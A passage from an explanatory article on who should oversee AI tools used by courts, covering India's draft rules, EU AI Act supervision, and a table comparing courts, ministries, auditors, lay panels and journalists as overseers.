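But the ruling makes detection harder. Each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand documents from the other, but a dismissal at this stage ends the case before that happens. An appeal court normally works from the case record, which won't contain the judge's exchanges with a chatbot. Phillips also took a risk by suing. Earlier in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada issued an *Order to Show Cause* telling him to defend himself against a further sanction. Yona explains that the court might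 declare him a "vexatious litigant", a label for people who abuse the courts with repeated claims.

India's draft makes the official who uses AI solely accountable for the decision, so the official couldn't blame an opaque system or an invented precedent for a plainly wrong ruling. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes an Indian trial court that relied on precedents fabricated by AI. But a real precedent that supports the wrong party is much harder to notice than a fabricated one.

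The draft's complaints procedure is narrower than its principle of accountability. A party harmed by a prohibited use of AI can apply to the same court that used the system. A complaint about a permitted research tool that always ranked pro-landlord precedents first would not clearly qualify, although the party could still appeal or use other existing remedies.

In the EU, companies that break the rules for high-risk AI systems can face large fines, but each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies. A court could therefore break the same rule as a private arbitration service and pay nothing.

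### Choosing an overseer

The table compares the bodies that could use these powers. The best-placed body isn't always the most independent. The last column is largely inference, because surveys haven't asked people whom they would trust to check an AI judge.

| Overseer | Independence | Access to data | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court itself | Low: it chose the system and benefits from a good result | Complete | Low among people who distrust judges |
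| A ministry | Independent of judges, but often has policies at stake | Depends on its legal powers | Depends on trust in the government |
| An independent auditor | High if the court and supplier don't choose or pay it | Good if a law grants it | Probably higher, if it publishes its methods |
| A lay panel | High if chosen at random | Only what the court or auditor provides | Possibly high, but untested |
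| Journalists and researchers | High, though some have funders or political aims | Poor without public records | Varies by outlet and audience |

Courts have the best access and can correct a fault fastest. India's draft would leave nearly all oversight with them. Its national supervisory body would have at least twelve members, six of them judges, and the Chief Justice would nominate most of the others. The draft reserves no seat for litigants or their organisations. Leaving oversight with the courts protects them from political pressure, but people who distrust judges would have to accept the judges' word.

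A ministry could avoid that problem but create a worse one, because governments are parties to many lawsuits. Satterthwaite warns that public agencies or private companies undermine judicial independence when they influence courts' AI tools. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, 44 per cent of people have low or no trust in their government, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. A ministry may also lack the data, as the Dutch ministry did when e-Court kept its caseload secret.

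The AI Act assigns supervision of AI systems used in courts mainly to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. They can demand documents from suppliers, but they may not interfere with judges' decisions. It is hard to review the software without also reviewing those decisions, because a finding that a system misapplies the disrepair rule implies that judges who signed its drafts got the law wrong. An auditor could report the pattern of errors and leave each case to an appeal court.

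Journalists and researchers have the weakest legal powers, yet they did much of the detection in the cases described here. Debt advisers' criticism and press coverage preceded the Dutch courts' decision to stop approving e-Court's awards, and ProPublica tested COMPAS from outside. Both efforts relied on material that somebody had made available, and a ban like France's on analysing judges could stop similar work.

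Lay panels could decide the sampled cases where the statute leaves room for judgment, but they would need an auditor to draw the sample. The auditor needs outsiders who can repeat its calculations from published data. If a law gives only one body access, bribing or pressuring that body may be enough to hide a fault.
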